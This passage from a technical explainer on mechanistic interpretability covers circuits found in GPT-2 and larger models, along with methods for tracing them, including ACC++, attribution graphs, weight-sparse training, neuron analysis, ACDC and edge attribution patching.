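| MLP 9 | 28% | 32% |
| MLP 10 | 56% | 16% |

Seven heads find the start year and copy it to the end of the sentence. From their output alone, we would expect the model to continue with "32", giving a war that lasted from 1732 to 1732, so an account of only the heads would leave out the comparison. The copied year is an input to a further calculation, whereas in the name circuit copying the right word is the last step.

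### How MLP layers can compare years

A single neuron can't compare two years, because its activation only scales a fixed vector. If $a_n(s)$ is the activation of neuron $n$ for start year $s$, and $v_n(y)$ is how much its vector favours end year $y$, the neurons together contribute

$$\sum_n a_n(s)\, v_n(y)$$

The start year changes how strongly a neuron favours its end years, but not which ones it favours, so it takes several neurons together to favour different end years for different start years. In an invented example with the end years 20, 40, 60 and 80, one neuron is always active and favours 60 and 80, and another is active only for early start years and favours 20 and 40. For a start year of 10, both are active and their sum favours all four end years. For a start year of 50, only the first is active, so the sum favours only 60 and 80.

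Hanna and colleagues found a similar but less clear pattern in MLP 10. Most of its 3,072 neurons had almost no effect on the task. The ten most important neurons together made a rough comparison, which became sharper with the top 100 or 200.

This explains how the neurons could produce the right output, but not how they use the start year. The representations of start years in the residual stream form an ordered curve. Removing the dimensions that contain this curve hardly affected performance, even though the curve seemed a natural basis for comparing years. Removing all the information about the year that a linear method could extract from the heads' outputs lowered the score only from 81.7% to 64.7%.

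The evidence for the components themselves is stronger. Hanna and colleagues gave the real start year to the paths in the circuit and 01 to the rest of the model, which left a score of 72.7%. Swapping the two inputs lowered the score to −36.6%, meaning that the model gave invalid years more probability than valid ones.

They also traced where the heads' values come from. At the start year's position, these depend mainly on MLPs 0 to 3 and three heads in layer 0. Computing the values from a prompt whose start year ends in 01 destroyed performance, while doing the same for the queries and keys lowered it by 15%. This makes sense because the heads should attend to the same place whatever the year, but what they copy from there must change with it.

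### Where the greater-than circuit is active

The same circuit works for some other prompts. With everything outside it patched, it recovered 98.8% of performance on "started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17", where YY stands for the varying digits, and 88.9% on a prompt about a price range. It recovered only 67.8% on a list of rising years, which Hanna and colleagues raised to 90.3% by adding one MLP layer and two heads to the circuit.

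The greater-than circuit is also active when it shouldn't be. Given "ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17", GPT-2 small should choose an earlier year, but it uses the same circuit and chooses a later one. It makes the same mistake with years BC. Yet on "17YY is smaller than 17", where a later year would be right, it relies on other components and repeats the number. The model therefore seems to use the circuit when the text resembles a range, without reliably detecting whether a later number is correct.

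### Reusing heads for another task

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) asked whether the name circuit also helps with tasks that don't involve names. They first found a similar name circuit in GPT-2 medium, then gave the model prompts like "On the table, I see a green cup, a black pen and a red ball. What color is the pen?" Each prompt began with a solved example. The model always answered with one of the three colours, but it chose the right one only 49.6% of the time.

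Merullo and colleagues traced the circuit backwards from the output. Mover heads attend to the colours and copy one. Their queries depend on three main "content-gatherer" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the object in the question. Those heads' values depend on duplicate-token and induction heads, which link that object to its earlier mention. When the researchers stopped the content-gatherer heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about the same as choosing among three colours at random. Doing the same to random heads from the same layers had no effect.

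Most of these heads also belong to the name circuit. If we take the top 2% of heads at each stage, the two circuits contain 32 heads between them and share 25 (78%). Of the other seven, the three content-gatherer heads are only in the colour circuit, while three S-inhibition heads and a negative name mover are only in the name circuit. Repetition helps the mover heads find what to copy in the colour circuit, but in the name circuit it marks what they should avoid.

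The S-inhibition heads are active on the colour task too, but they attend to right and wrong colours alike. Merullo and colleagues therefore forced these heads and the negative mover to attend equally to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes.

The researchers had to specify which colours were wrong, so this doesn't show that GPT-2 medium could solve the task unaided. Part of the gain is also unsurprising, because the negative mover lowers the logit of whatever it attends to. Directing it to the wrong colours was enough to raise accuracy to 78.1%. Changing only the S-inhibition heads is a better test, because if they work as they do in the name circuit, they should act through the mover heads. This change raised accuracy to 81.5%, and the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours, as predicted.

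Circuits for other tasks share fewer components with the name circuit. Merullo and colleagues found 18 components for the greater-than task in GPT-2 medium, of which three also belong to the name circuit and four to the colour circuit. The circuit for naming capital cities has 16 components. Four of them, all mover heads, also belong to both the name and colour circuits.

The overlap also depends on the model. Of the ten heads with the largest direct effects on each task, the two tasks shared five in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. But in GPT-2 XL, four of the ten heads from the name task acted as mover heads on both tasks. Larger models have more heads available for the same job, so comparing which heads matter may miss a similarity in what they do.

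### Tracking objects in boxes

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied a harder task in larger models, mainly CodeLlama-13B. A prompt lists the contents of seven boxes, describes changes such as "Put the watch into Box 1", and asks what one box contains. The obvious way to solve the task is to update the contents after each change.

To test for this, they trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a piece of information from the model's activations. At the last token, probes predicted whether a mentioned object was in the box being asked about with nearly 90% accuracy, but probes for which box each mentioned object was in scored below 30%. The box's states also did not appear in order across the layers, from earliest to latest. The model seems to collect the relevant information about one box when the question comes,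 without keeping a running record of all seven.

Path patching identified four groups of heads that find an object in the box:

- Group D acts where the text first gives the box's number, and collects the position of the object among those listed.
- Group C acts at the box's number in the question. It attends to the earlier mention and copies the position.
- Group B acts at the last token, attends to the number in the question, and passes the position to group A.
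- Group A attends to the object at that position and raises its logit.

As in the name circuit, the heads that copy the answer use a position signal from earlier heads. The model uses the same general procedure for objects in the initial list and objects added later, but the heads in groups C and D are mostly different in the two cases.

Removing an object works differently. Tang and colleagues found a "remove tag" at the object's name in the instruction, and erasing it with the help of a probe made the model list the object again. The tag makes the object less likely as an answer for every box, not just the one in the instruction. In the original test this does no harm, because no two boxes contain the same kind of object. Tang and colleagues predicted that it would cause errors on three new kinds of prompt, and measured how often the model wrongly left the object out:

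| Prompt | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Remove an object from a box that doesn't contain it | 84% | 49% |
| Remove an object from one box when another has the same kind | 56% | 27% |
| Remove an object and then put it in a box | 62% | 1% |

In CodeLlama-13B, erasing the tag corrected 66%, 73% and 24% of these errors respectively. The lower rate for the third kind suggests another problem, such as the model losing track of the order of the instructions. Tang and colleagues couldn't find the heads that use the tag, so they have a circuit for adding objects but only part of one for removing them.

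### What the circuits have in common

| Model | Task | Main components | Main composition | Role of MLP layers | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer attention-only model | Repeating a sequence | Previous-token and induction heads | Key | None in the model | Strong for the main connection, though the model uses other routes too |
| GPT-2 small | Choosing a name | 26 heads | Value, then query | Needed but unexplained | Strong for most heads' roles on similar prompts |
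| Four-layer attention-only model | Completing a docstring | Eight heads | Query and key together | None in the model | Moderate, with individual connections untested |
| GPT-2 small | Choosing a later year | Seven heads and MLPs 8–11 | Value, then heads into MLPs | Make the comparison | Strong for the components, weak for how the MLPs compare years |
| GPT-2 medium | Choosing an object's colour | Duplicate-token, induction, content-gatherer and mover heads | Value, then query | Not examined | Moderate, with a successful prediction about the mover heads |
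| CodeLlama-13B | Tracking objects in boxes | Four groups of heads, and a remove tag | Value, then query | Not examined | Moderate for adding objects, partial for removing them |

In most of these circuits, early heads detect a match or record what came before, and this information determines where later heads attend and what they copy. But this similarity partly reflects the choice of tasks. In every task except the year task, the answer appears in the prompt, so some head has to copy it to the final position. Merullo and colleagues also chose the colour task because its solution looked similar to the name circuit's.

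MLP layers matter more when the answer isn't in the prompt. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) studied how GPT-2 small and three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters predict whether the next noun is a person or a thing. For example, "The victim was examined by the" calls for a person, while "The victim was blinded by the" could continue with a thing. The most important components were mostly MLP layers. The attention heads attended to similar positions in both cases, so the difference must have been more in the information they moved from those positions.

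Most circuit studies use one or a few sentence templates, which make it easy to match prompts token by token. But a circuit found with one template may not explain the same ability on other prompts. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) compares GPT-2 small's circuits for subject-verb agreement across templates and reports little overlap. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a circuit found on one variant of a task reproduced the model's behaviour on another variant in fewer than half of the pairs tested.

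The second result is better evidence of different mechanisms, because circuits with different connections can still do the same job. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that structurally different circuits for common and rare words were largely interchangeable, though only in one model family and on two tasks. Some circuits do carry over to new prompts. The verb agreement circuit in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) worked with new subjects and verbs and with most changes to the template, but not when an adverb came before the verb.

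A circuit can work on new sentences but fail when the possible answers change too. Punzo and colleagues tested their GPT-2 small circuit on sentences from another dataset, and it was right 95% of the time when the possible answers stayed the same. When they also replaced the possible answers with named people and things, the circuit was right only 5% of the time, while the full model was right 86% of the time.

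Studies also tend to exclude prompts on which the model fails. Punzo and colleagues kept only the pairs that each model completed correctly, 4,721 of 9,532 for GPT-2 small. A circuit found this way explains how the model succeeds on those pairs, but the failures may involve other components or the same ones working differently. Including failures can reveal more about a circuit. Merullo and colleagues could see the S-inhibition heads' unhelpful attention only because GPT-2 medium got their colour task wrong half the time.

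## What information passes along a connection?

In the circuit that chooses a name, the edge from head 8.6 to head 9.9 means that 9.9's query depends on what 8.6 writes, but it doesn't show which part of that output matters. Head 8.6 can write in 64 independent directions, and 9.9 may use only one of them. The signal is the part of the output that a later component uses. Researchers look for signals among the directions built into a head's weights, learned features, and the model's neurons.

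### Pairs of directions

A head's QK matrix carries out many comparisons between two positions at once. The singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard way to break up a matrix, separates them. For a head in GPT-2 small it gives up to 64 rank-one parts:

$$W_{QK} = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^T$$

Each part has a query direction $u_k$, a key direction $v_k$ and a strength $\sigma_k$. The query directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the key directions. Ignoring normalisation and biases, the attention score from position $i$ to position $j$ becomes

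$$x_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_k \sigma_k\, (u_k \cdot x_i)(v_k \cdot x_j)$$

An earlier component can affect this score through part $k$ only by writing along $u_k$ at the destination or along $v_k$ at the source, so each pair of directions is a possible channel.

In an invented example, a head has two pairs. The first has strength 4, and its key direction marks names, so "Mary" and "John" both have 1 of it. The second has strength 2, and its key direction is 1 at the first of the two names, "Mary", and −1 at the second, "John". If the stream at the final "to" has 1 of the first query direction and 0.5 of the second, the scores are

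$$\text{Mary: } 4 \times 1 \times 1 + 2 \times 0.5 \times 1 = 5 \qquad \text{John: } 4 \times 1 \times 1 + 2 \times 0.5 \times (-1) = 3$$

The first pair contributes most of both scores but raises them equally, so the second pair determines which name scores higher. If an earlier head changed the 0.5 to −0.5, the two scores would swap.

The same decomposition splits an OV matrix into parts, each of which reads one direction at the source and writes one direction at the destination. The mathematics doesn't guarantee that a trained model sends its signals along these directions, so researchers have to check.

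### A channel that selects a name

In *Talking Heads*, Merullo and colleagues looked for the channel between the S-inhibition heads and head 9.9. They split each S-inhibition head's OV matrix into its 64 parts and computed a composition score between each part and 9.9's QK matrix. In head 8.6, one part scored five standard deviations above the average of the others. Each of the other S-inhibition heads also had one dominant part. Two parts of the duplicate-token head 3.0 stood out in its connection to an S-inhibition head.

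They tested these parts by editing the weights to set one part's strength to zero, then measuring how much more head 9.9 attended to the right name than to the first occurrence of the wrong one. Removing the top part of a single head usually lowered this gap by 7–14%, although removing the one in head 7.3 had little effect. A 7–14% drop is sizeable for one of a head's 64 parts, since the other S-inhibition heads were still working.

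They then replaced head 8.10's whole output with a multiple of the direction that its top part writes. Scaling this vector one way made 9.9 avoid the first name in the sentence, and scaling it the other way made 9.9 avoid the second. The vector came from the weights, not the prompt, so it could not have carried the identity of a name. This is direct evidence that the position signal is at least partly an amount along one line, with "first" and "second" at opposite ends.

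The channel also affects the answer. Swapping its contents between matched prompts reduced the logit difference by 97.5% and changed the preferred name in 35% of cases. A direction that Makelov and colleagues optimised for this purpose did only slightly better, at 111.5% and 45.1%. Merullo and colleagues took their directions from the weights without searching for ones that change the answer, so their patch is less likely to activate a dormant route.

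The same channel also limits GPT-2 on another task. The model sees a list of objects, then a second list with one object missing, and has to name the missing one. Merullo and colleagues set three parts of the S-inhibition heads to values that direct head 9.9 to the correct position in the list. Accuracy rose from 64% to 86% with three objects, and reached about 51% with eight, roughly the same as the unedited model with four. They had to know the correct position to choose the values, so the result shows that the channel can select an object but doesn't show that the model had worked out which one was missing. With about ten or more objects, the regions that select different objects in the three-dimensional space of these values became small and fragmented.

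They found no comparably simple channel for key composition between previous-token heads and induction heads. Their scores for queries and keys don't apply directly to newer models that encode position by rotating queries and keys, because the rotation makes the effective QK matrix depend on the distance between two tokens.

### Tracing signals with ACC++

Merullo and colleagues already knew which heads to examine. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, developed a method called ACC++ that traces signals through a model from a single run on a single prompt. It improves on an earlier method, ACC, short for attention-causal communication. Its steps are:

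1. Choose one head, a destination token, and a source token to which the head attends strongly.
2. Split the stream at the destination into the outputs of all earlier components, then split each output along the head's query directions. For head 9.9 this gives more than 7,500 pieces, each written by one component along one direction.
3. Score each piece by how much it contributes to the attention weight on the source token.
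4. Remove the highest-scoring piece, recompute the attention weight, and continue until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed pieces are the signals.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with the key directions, removing each piece from all source positions at once.

ACC++ starts tracing from the components that directly affect the answer. When a signal comes from an earlier head, ACC++ examines that head's attention in the same way, and continues until no attention is left to explain.

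The scoring has to allow for competition between tokens. If a piece adds $c_j$ to the attention score of token $j$, and $s$ is the chosen source token, the piece's score is

$$\int_0^1 p_s(t)\Big(c_s - \sum_j p_j(t)\, c_j\Big)\,dt$$

where $p_j(t)$ is the attention weight on token $j$ when all the attention scores are multiplied by $t$. The bracket compares what the piece adds to the chosen token with what it adds to the tokens on average. Suppose that a head can attend to three names and that only three pieces matter:

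| Piece | Adds to "Mary" | Adds to first "John" | Adds to second "John" | Piece's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head X, direction 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Head Y, direction 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| First MLP layer, direction 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0.63 |

The attention weight on "Mary" is 0.96. Removing head X's piece lowers it to 0.58, and removing head Y's as well lowers it to 0.33. This is below the threshold of 0.5, so these two pieces are the signals. The MLP layer's piece adds 2 to the score for "Mary" and to the scores for the other names, so the piece itself gets a score of zero.

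For the name task, Franco and colleagues set the threshold at 2.5 times the weight each token would get if the head attended to all tokens equally. With fourteen tokens, this is about 0.18. They chose the factor by looking at how attention weights were distributed in each model and have no general rule for choosing it. A lower factor gives a larger graph.

ACC selected directions and components separately and used a linear approximation to attention, so it included components that did not affect the attention weight. The table compares the average graph for one prompt of the name task in three models, including Google's Gemma-2 2B. The last column gives the share of ACC++ signals that passed an interpretability test.

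| Model | ACC graph | ACC++ graph | Interpretable signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 205 nodes, 639 edges | 85 nodes, 154 edges | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 123 nodes, 354 edges | 76 nodes, 147 edges | 50% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 nodes, 7,086 edges | 87 nodes, 215 edges | 31% |

To test whether each signal was interpretable, Franco and colleagues collected the passages in which it was strongest and had a language model describe what they had in common. They then gave a judge model 20 of these passages mixed with 20 random ones, and it labelled which fitted the description. They counted a signal as interpretable if the judge matched the strong-signal passages to the description significantly more often than the random ones.

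The test sets a low bar. Franco and colleagues intend it to separate signals from noise, not to measure how good the descriptions are. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, and the judge's median accuracy was 70% in GPT-2 small, 65% in Pythia and 60% in Gemma. Features from sparse autoencoders, which researchers train specifically to separate a model's concepts, had reached 76% in earlier work. But most ACC++ signals lay along a single direction, which is good evidence that the SVD directions are a natural way to divide up what a head reads.

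An ACC++ graph explains attention weights, so it has no edge for a connection that acts only through a head's values, and the trace stops at MLP layers. For example, Gemma-2 2B completes "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the trace, the MLP in layer 17 writes a signal at "is" that makes head 18.5 attend to "Dallas", and this head then moves "Austin" to the end of the sentence. The trace doesn't explain how the MLP produced the signal.

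The steps above also test only whether the head's attention would change, not whether the answer would. Franco and colleagues tested the effect on the answer separately by removing signals while the model did the name task. Removing these signals often changed performance more than removing random ones did, although it hardly changed the stream itself.

### One head, different signals

Because ACC++ gives each prompt its own graph, Franco and colleagues could compare graphs across wordings of the name task. In GPT-2 small, the graphs fell into two groups, depending on whether the correct name came first or second. In Pythia-160M, they fell into many smaller groups, depending on the wording of the sentence.

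Head 9.9 appears in both of GPT-2's groups but receives different signals at the final "to". In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the correct name, "Kelly", comes second. Four heads write a signal at "Kelly" that the describing model labelled "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 writes the matching signal at "to", so 9.9 attends to "Kelly". In "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", the correct name, "Justin", comes first. The describing model gave the signals in this prompt vaguer labels, about parallel structures that repeat an earlier element.

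Franco and colleagues conclude that the model identifies the name by different mechanisms in the two cases, but part of the difference may have a simpler explanation. They found that the combined signals reaching head 9.9 in the two groups pointed in roughly opposite directions (a negative cosine similarity). The channel that Merullo and colleagues found would also produce this, because it selects the first or second name by changing sign. The signals at the names themselves are better evidence for two mechanisms, but interpreting them depends on labels that Franco and colleagues call suggestive.

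In either case, a graph that shows only which heads are connected would hide the difference. Wang and colleagues averaged over both name orders for much of their analysis. That average shows that head 9.9 receives input from the S-inhibition heads, but not that the input differs between the two orders.

### Features as the parts of a circuit

Researchers can instead begin with parts they can describe and then trace how those parts affect one another. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced a model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder. Like an ordinary transcoder, it reproduces the MLP outputs from features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature reads the stream at one layer but can contribute to the output of that MLP layer and all later ones. This shortens paths by merging long chains of similar features that activate one another, but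 it can also hide repeated steps that the original model performs.

Researchers trained cross-layer transcoders for an 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. When it replaced the MLP layers, the model's top prediction stayed the same on half of the test prompts, which excluded very easy ones.

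Since that isn't close enough to explain a particular answer, they build a corrected version for each prompt. At every layer and position, they add an error term equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's. They also hold the attention patterns and the normalisation divisors at their values from the original run. The corrected version then gives exactly the original output, and the input to each feature $t$, before its threshold, is a simple sum:

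$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activity of an earlier feature, and $w_{s \to t}$ is its virtual weight to feature $t$ along all direct routes, including those through attention heads. Tokens and error terms contribute in the same way. Each term is an edge in an attribution graph. Using only the features active on one prompt also removes many of the interference weights that clutter the full set of connections.

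Holding attention fixed makes this sum possible. If the attention patterns could change, a feature's effect would depend on every other feature that influenced the same softmax, so no single number could describe the edge.

Ameisen and colleagues examine how the 18-layer model continues the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate features that favour the word's first letter in the right position in the acronym. These in turn activate features that raise the logit of "DAG". When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the activity of the features for "Digital" or "Analytics", the features that favour an answer starting with "DA" became weaker, as expected from the graph. The word "National" had little influence in the graph. They suspect that it mainly affects where heads attend, an effect the graph leaves out.

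The error terms measure how much remains unexplained. In a representative graph from the 18-layer model, 80% of the inputs to its parts, weighted by importance, came from features or tokens and 20% from errors. But only 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the tokens, because a longer path is more likely to include an error term. The other 39% began at error terms, which have no inputs to trace. The unexplained share is much larger for some prompts. On a garbled request for malicious software, nearly everything at the garbled words was error, so the graph could not explain why Claude refused.

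### Explaining attention with pairs of features

Holding attention fixed leaves out the most interesting step of induction. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph has an edge from "Sally" to the answer but doesn't show why any head attended to "Sally".

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled this gap by splitting the attention score in the same way as the stream. Suppose the stream at the destination is a sum of features $f$ with activities $a_f$, and the stream at the source is a sum of features $g$ with activities $b_g$. Leaving aside bias and error terms, the score is

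$$\sum_{f,\,g} a_f\, b_g\; f^T W_{QK}\, g$$

Each term in the attention score belongs to a pair of features, one from the query side and one from the key side. Kamath and colleagues also calculated how much each head contributes to each edge. Because long routes through several heads would have made this impractical, they used features from sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. With these features, the effects of MLP layers are no longer linear, whereas transcoders keep them linear.

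In the "Aunt Sally" example, one group of heads attends from the first "Sally" to the "Aunt" before it, because features for first names match features for titles. These heads write a feature at "Sally" that roughly means "name of an aunt or uncle". At the second "Aunt", later heads attend to "Sally" partly because their queries match names in general and partly because they match the name of an aunt or uncle. When Kamath and colleagues removed this feature from the keys of 3–10% of heads, the model stopped answering "Sally" and gave common names for aunts instead. They suspect they had to change so many heads because other heads compensate, as in self-repair.

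In a later example on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, an attention head matches sounds. It attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream", because a feature for the vowel sound at the end of a line matches a feature for a position after an "ee" sound. This is the two-step induction circuit again, but with a more abstract record than "the previous token was A".

A list of feature pairs explains an attention score but does not necessarily explain the attention weight, which also depends on the scores of all the other tokens. Kamath and colleagues still had to look for important competition between tokens by hand, whereas ACC++ includes it in its scoring. The number of pairs is also a problem, since 100 active features at each of two positions make 10,000 pairs for every head. Error terms are another problem. In a multiple-choice question, Kamath and colleagues found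 that heads attend to a "correct answer" feature, but error terms hid how the model had worked out which answer was correct.

### Training a model with few connections

Transcoders and sparse autoencoders are approximations that researchers add after training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI instead trained models whose own connections are few enough to read. After each training step, they set all but the largest entries in each weight matrix to zero, leaving about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. They trained the models on Python code and looked for circuits made of individual neurons, single channels of attention heads, and single coordinates of the residual stream. Because each component reads and writes only a few coordinates, individual coordinates can have meanings of their own, unlike those of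 an ordinary transformer.

One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 edges, determines whether a string closes with a single or a double quotation mark. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive at any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second's as its value, so it attends to the opening mark and copies a number whose sign gives the type. Each connection in this circuit carries one number with a known meaning, and the circuit works almost perfectly when the rest of the model's activations are replaced by their averages.

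Across 20 simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary dense model with the same loss. More complex circuits were harder to isolate. The nodes in the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections, and the circuit uses about a fifth of them. The six main channels of a circuit that tracks nested brackets have 283 connections to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues think it would be hard to trace that circuit without examples of the task.

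The bracket circuit measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a bracket signal over the whole text, so a very long list should dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. This prediction was correct, and long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability. Dense models may therefore use a similar average, although a different mechanism could produce the same error.

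*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) studies this question at the level of single weights. A substantial share of the non-zero weights in these models had explanations that passed the paper's tests, a far larger share than in dense models.

The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues doubt that sparse models will match dense models' efficiency. As a possible way around this, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing four-layer dense one, with learned maps between the two. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and mapped the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to use the other mark. A similar experiment on another task had a weaker effect. Used this way, though, the sparse model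 is itself a replacement for the model under study.

The retraining method that Draye and colleagues applied to GPT-2 is less drastic, because it starts from a finished model and removes attention connections instead of weights. They also applied it to OLMo-7B, which has 7 billion parameters. That model kept 0.44% of its attention connections, and its loss rose from 2.25 to 2.29. Circuits in the retrained models had up to 100 times fewer edges, and it was easier to identify which heads carried an edge between two transcoder features. But the method removes only attention connections, so it doesn't train the MLP layers to be simpler, and retraining may change the mechanisms researchers wanted to study.

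### Are ordinary neurons enough?

Researchers turned to learned features because individual neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as one in an image model that responds to both cats and the fronts of cars. But Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders, and that about 100 neurons were enough for a subject-verb agreement circuit.

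The research company Goodfire made a broader case in October and November 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that he and others misread the original evidence. In 2019, he and Olah found a circuit in which an image model's car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there. He now says no later neuron reads that combination. When the model's architecture was changed but its size and training data stayed the same, he could easily interpret 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer, where almost none had made sense before.

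Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if a neuron's positive and negative activity are counted separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He calls the audit preliminary and warns that the figures depend on how much weak activity is counted and what qualifies as a single job. He says most apparent mixtures of jobs developed from one idea. For example, a neuron for "iy" came to respond during training to "diy" and then to "do it yourself".

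Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) provide more systematic evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run raised the loss by only 2.9%. They then traced what makes each neuron active and how later neurons use its output. Most neurons had a single role, or one that mattered far more than the rest. AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and a judge model used these descriptions to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be strongly active in a passage.

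The 95% figure is for distinguishing such passages from random text, which is easier than distinguishing them from closely related text. A harder test replaced a neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description. This reversed 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron. The descriptions capture much of what strong activations do but are less informative about weak ones. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

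Ameisen and colleagues had judged neurons less favourably, finding that transcoders did substantially better on every measure they used, including how interpretable the units were. But they kept only activations above a threshold, while Tigges and colleagues also kept strongly negative ones. The two groups also studied different models, so neither result settles the question for the other's models.

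Analyzing neurons could also fill a gap in ACC++. When a trace reaches an MLP layer, as it did in the "Dallas" example, one could look for the neurons that wrote the signal and what activated them. Neuron analysis doesn't explain attention, so the two methods would cover different parts of the computation.

| Approach | What passes along a connection | Gains | Gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACC++ | One component's output along one direction | Explains attention in the original model from a single run | Stops at MLP layers, and many signals have no clear description |
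| Attribution graphs | The activity of a learned feature | Describes MLP computation in readable steps | Studies an imitation of the MLP layers, leaves errors, and needs a separate analysis of attention |
| Weight-sparse models | A number carried by a single weight | Can give complete small circuits, down to the weights | Needs far more computing power and explains a different model from those in use |
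| Neurons | The activity of one MLP neuron | Keeps the original model's own units, with no imitation to train | Describes weak activity poorly and leaves attention to other methods |

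## How far can circuit tracing be automated?

Wang and colleagues traced the name circuit through many rounds of path patching, deciding after each round what to test next. GPT-2 small has 32,491 possible connections, including those involving the MLP layers, the embedding and the output. Several methods now search these connections automatically, and some need only a few runs of the model.

### Deleting edges one at a time

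Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery). A researcher supplies prompts, matching counterfactual prompts and a threshold $\tau$. ACDC starts from the full graph of connections, $G$, and removes edges from a working copy, $H$:

1. Visit the components in reverse order, beginning at the output.
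2. For each edge into the current component, replace what passes along it with its value on the counterfactual prompt, and run the model.
3. Delete the edge permanently if the output hardly changes, meaning that

$$D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H \text{ without the edge}) - D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

4. Continue until every component has had its turn.

Deleted edges keep their counterfactual values for the rest of the search, so the order of the tests can matter. Suppose a copying head needs input from only one of two heads, and either is enough. ACDC deletes the edge from whichever head it tests first and then has to keep the other, so the graph omits the backup. Conmy and colleagues saw the order affect their results in one experiment.

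ACDC's best-known result is on the greater-than task. It kept 68 edges of GPT-2 small, all of which belong to the circuit that Hanna, Liu and Variengien had traced by hand. These edges included all five of that circuit's component types. Conmy and colleagues' version of the hand-traced circuit has 262 edges, so ACDC found about a quarter of them.

That result came from one threshold. ACDC was also scored across many thresholds on how well it separated the hand-traced edges from the rest, where 1 is perfect. On the greater-than task, it scored 0.853 when it measured changes by KL divergence, but only 0.461 when it used the task's own probability measure, as it had to produce the 68-edge graph.

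On the name task, one ACDC run found nine heads that were together sufficient for the task, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified. None was a negative name mover. When ACDC measured changes by logit difference, it missed the negative name movers at every threshold, because cutting them off improves the score. With KL divergence it found them, but only at a threshold so low that it kept 443 edges, including edges from heads that Wang and colleagues had not reported. Some of those extra heads may be errors, but others may be real parts of the circuit that the manual search missed.

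ACDC's results also depend on the values it uses to replace activations. Conmy and colleagues tested it on two tiny transformers with weights compiled from known programs. It recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros, but scored only 0.68 and 0.20 with counterfactual values. In the language models, counterfactual values worked better than zeros when KL divergence was the metric. A researcher studying an unfamiliar behaviour has no known circuit to help choose between such settings.

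### Scoring every edge at once

ACDC needs a separate run for each edge it tests. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, avoid this by estimating the effect of each replacement from a gradient. Their method is called edge attribution patching, or EAP.

Let $z_u$ be what component $u$ writes on the original prompt and $z_u'$ what it writes on the counterfactual. Replacing the first with the second along the edge to component $v$ changes $v$'s input, $x_v$, by $z_u' - z_u$. If $L$ is the quantity of interest, such as the logit difference, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

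$$L(x_v + z_u' - z_u) \;\approx\; L(x_v) + (z_u' - z_u) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_v}$$

The last term is the edge's score, which is the change in the sender's output times the gradient at the receiver. Running the model once on each prompt gives all the outputs, and one backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives the gradient at every receiver. Three passes are enough to score every edge for one pair of prompts, and the highest-scoring edges form the circuit.

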